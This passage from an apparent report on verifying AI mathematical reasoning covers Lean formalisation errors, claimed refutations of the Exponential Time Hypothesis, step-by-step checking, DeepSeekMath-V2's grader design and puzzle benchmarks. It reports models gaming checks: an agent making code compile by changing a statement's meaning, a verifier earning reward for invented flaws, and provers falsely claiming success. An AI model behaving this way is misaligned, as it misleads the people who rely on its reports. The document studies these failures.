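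That mistake would come to light, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum, which means that there is a point x where the function's value is at least as large as at every point y. Swapping the order of "there is an x" and "for every y" gives a different claim, that for every y there is some x with a value at least as large. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of it, and people could then use it in other proofs as if it were the real theorem.

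To measure how often such errors happen, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors caused most of the gap (23.8 percentage points). Feedback from Lean raised the share of statements that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional statements, and the agent had sometimes fixed the code by changing the statement's meaning.

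Newer models make far fewer of these errors. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements, without the agent's tools. A further review found only four translation errors among the 54 compiling statements that a judge had rejected. The true number is probably higher, because the human audits found that about 4% of the statements the judges accepted were also wrong.

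Research-level statements are harder to check than textbook ones. According to a Xena post, a recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain. The post also covers the mathematics papers OpenAI released in autumn 2026. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper had Lean code could easily have assumed so.

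### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The algorithm that Anthropic's model found is for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on October 26, 2026. The algorithm in OpenAI's paper, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, has a running time of about

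2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower time:

2^O(n (log log n)² / √(log n))

The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero in both formulas, so it eventually falls below any constant c. If log n is 2⁴⁰, for example, the factors are about 0.00004 and 0.0015, ignoring constants. The theorem Lean checked is therefore weaker than the one in the paper, but it still refutes ETH.

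A test run couldn't have shown whether OpenAI's algorithm refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The evidence is the proof, so it matters whether the formal statement is right. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with the intended result and found the statement correct for the slower running time.

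For Anthropic's proof, AI models compared the formal statement with the paper. According to Novaknown, both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was replicating the proofs independently, pointed out this difference on the day of the announcements. Eleven days later, he reported checks that closed the gap, although some of the connecting steps are still in prose.

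People soon had simpler proofs to rely on instead of the original write-ups, and none of these required anyone to read the 14 million tokens. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within two days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another that appeared a month later.

### A correct formal proof of a faulty argument

Lean can also confirm a theorem without confirming the written argument for it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of it. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The model found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Anyone who relied on the successful check to judge the original proof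 would have missed its error.

The researchers found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the Lean version requires five and uses a different series. The researchers say the Lean proof isn't evidence for each step of the written proof, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches matter to a reader who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its intermediate results, but not to someone who only needs the theorem.

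### Translating one step at a time

Researchers have also tried to check the written argument itself by translating each step separately. In *Safe*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o turn each step of a solution into a Lean statement, which a prover model then tried to prove. In the earlier example, a student turned 3(x − 2) = 12 into 3x − 2 = 12. The Lean statement would be that the first equation implies the second, which can't be proved because x = 6 satisfies only the first. The student's later lines would pass because each follows from the line before, so the check would isolate the one bad step.

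Each step in *Safe* ends in one of four states:

- it needs no check, for instance because it only repeats or summarises
- the translation failed
- the prover proved the statement
- the prover couldn't prove it

A proof attempt can fail because the step is false, the translation is wrong or the prover is too weak. A small network therefore combines the states into one score for the solution, which the researchers use alongside a PRM's score. The prover proved over 80% of the translated statements, but this figure excludes steps that never became valid Lean. Lean suits algebra and number theory better than geometry and combinatorics, so the share of steps this method can check depends heavily on the subject.

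A Lean translation of a reasoning step can compile even if it doesn't mean the same thing as the step. To catch this, *HERMES* (2025) has a model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original step. Even an accurate translation may test too little. For example, if a solver gets 16/64 = 1/4 by cancelling the sixes, a Lean proof of the equation would not reveal that the method is invalid. The Lean statement has to include the rule the solver used as well as the result.

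Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, address both problems. A language model breaks a proof into small transitions, records the assumptions and goal before and after each one, and rates how suspicious each transition looks. Translating everything would be too expensive, so the system concentrates on the earliest suspicious transition and a few before it. It then scores each Lean statement for faithfulness:

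faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall match

If a translation keeps only one of two necessary assumptions, its premises score 0.5. If its conclusion scores a perfect 1 and its overall match scores 0.9, its faithfulness score is about 0.64. Lean's result counts as evidence only if the translated statement is faithful enough.

On 350 olympiad problems, the system agreed with expert labels on where the first error was, or that there was none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 judging the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. The gain comes from the whole procedure, including the finer division of the proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate what Lean adds. All the olympiad problems came from algebra and number theory, where translation into Lean is easiest.

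Training reasoning models to write the formal proof themselves has worked poorly. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) required a complete Lean proof after each trace. Only 13.8% of attempts received the reward on one set of logic problems, and 4.4% on a harder set. The proofs that compiled typically used a single automatic tactic, which finds a proof by itself and so shows almost nothing about the steps in the trace. Final-answer accuracy and the soundness of the reasoning were both lower than with ordinary outcome training.

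### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof written in ordinary language doesn't have to be translated into a formal language, but it needs a reliable grader. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1-Zero's training because it had no way to score them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek trained a grader. They collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write solutions, and paid experts to score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete, rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

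The verifier reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score. Its reward depends on how close this score s′ is to the expert's score s:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This allows reward hacking, because a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns the full reward even if the flaw it reports doesn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the reported problems exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this rating. The average quality rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also supplied these quality ratings, so the rise may partly reflect the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rates highly.

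The prover, which writes the proofs, also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the prover's own grade matches the verifier's and its reasons for that grade are sound. The table gives the prover's maximum reward in several cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Highest possible reward |
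|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always receives a higher reward for admitting a failure than for claiming that a failed proof is correct, and it receives the highest reward for a correct proof. This targets the false claims of success that Petrov and colleagues observed. It also encourages the prover to find and fix errors before it submits a proof.

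As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to label. The researchers then had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check any problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no review found a genuine problem, the proof got 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It can't correct for flaws that the verifier never notices, because a proof with only such flaws is labelled 1.

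For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 reviews. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 reviews. If each review has an independent 20% chance of catching a given flaw, the chance that all 64 miss it is less than one in a million, but they will all miss a flaw that the verifier can't recognise.

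Experts graded the final proofs, so the contest results don't depend on the verifier. The system solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. All three contests took place before the model's release, so its training data may have included some solutions. Later models did better, such as Claude Fable 5 at IMO 2026.

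The reward applies to the finished proof and the self-assessment, not to the exploration before them. The verifier also scores the proof as a whole, which avoids having to divide a raw trace into steps. Because the reward is still learned, the model can still hack it, though the extra checks reduce that risk.

### How well model graders agree with experts

How often model judges agree with people depends strongly on the task. Zhang and colleagues' two model judges agreed with the majority of a three-person panel on 54 of 59 Lean translations (91.5%), while pairs of people agreed on 76% to 91%. That task involves comparing two short statements, which is much easier than finding an error in a long proof. On long proofs, GPT-5.4 agreed with experts 72% to 75% of the time in tests by Wang and colleagues.

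A grader may also make mostly one kind of mistake. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, accepted most of the invalid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench*. At that rate, if half of all submitted proofs were invalid, 39% of those it accepted would be invalid.

Adding a second judge may not help much. In the *Beyond Compilation* tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Both may have been right most of the time, but models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Graders can also fall behind the models they grade. Most of GPT-5.2's rejections of work by Astra and Opus 5.5 were misjudgements or concerned ambiguous statements, so a score from an old grader may reflect the grader's limitations more than the new model's ability.

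### Puzzles checked by a simulator

If a task has exact rules, a program can test the output by running it. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models four kinds of puzzle: moving disks between pegs, jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river. They made each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and used a simulator to check every move of each proposed solution. They also compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write long reasoning, such as R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

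The ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models on easy puzzles, and sometimes better, while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero, and the researchers saw this collapse as evidence of a fundamental limitation.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, objects that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long list of moves. The disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, needs 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks. The table assumes that a model uses ten tokens per move and gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

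| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0 |

With 15 disks, the list of moves would be five times as long as the longest response R1-Zero could write. An output limit can't explain failures at ten disks, but a small, constant error rate per move could explain many of them. Accuracy would then collapse even though no move was harder than the others. The reply also notes that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution may just repeat a simple rule.

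Its other objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river puzzle, for example, six or more pairs can't cross under the usual rules if the boat holds only three people. A simulator that counts every unsolved puzzle as a failure will penalise a model that correctly recognises an impossible one. Test designers therefore have to confirm that each puzzle has a solution.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" suggests accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that prints the moves. A program for the Tower of Hanoi needs only a few lines, however many disks there are, and running it tests whether the model knows the method without making the model write out thousands of moves. But a run only tests the cases someone tries, and an incorrect program can pass many of them. Showing that a program works for every size would require a proof.

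The puzzle results accurately measured what those models wrote but poorly predicted what reasoning models would do next. Sixteen months later, models refuted ETH. A current model might still make a mistake when listing 32,767 moves, but the refutation shows that such a mistake would reveal little about its ability to solve hard problems.

### What checking the output leaves out

Many subjects have no formal rules for a program to apply. No simulator can determine whether a historical explanation is convincing or whether a contract covers an unusual case. In the physics question about the violin mute, a program could have checked the answer but not the faulty reason for it. A model grader can read such arguments, but it makes errors of its own.

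Checking an output also doesn't reveal how the model found it. A proof is equally valid whether the model worked it out, remembered it or copied it from a leaked solution, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to predict how the model will do on a new problem. It matters even more for an agent, which can do damage on the way to a correct result.

Finally, a failed attempt may leave no proof or program to check. When GPT-6 Astra replied in BrokenArXiv that it couldn't prove a statement, only its reasoning could show whether it had come close to recognizing that the statement was false.
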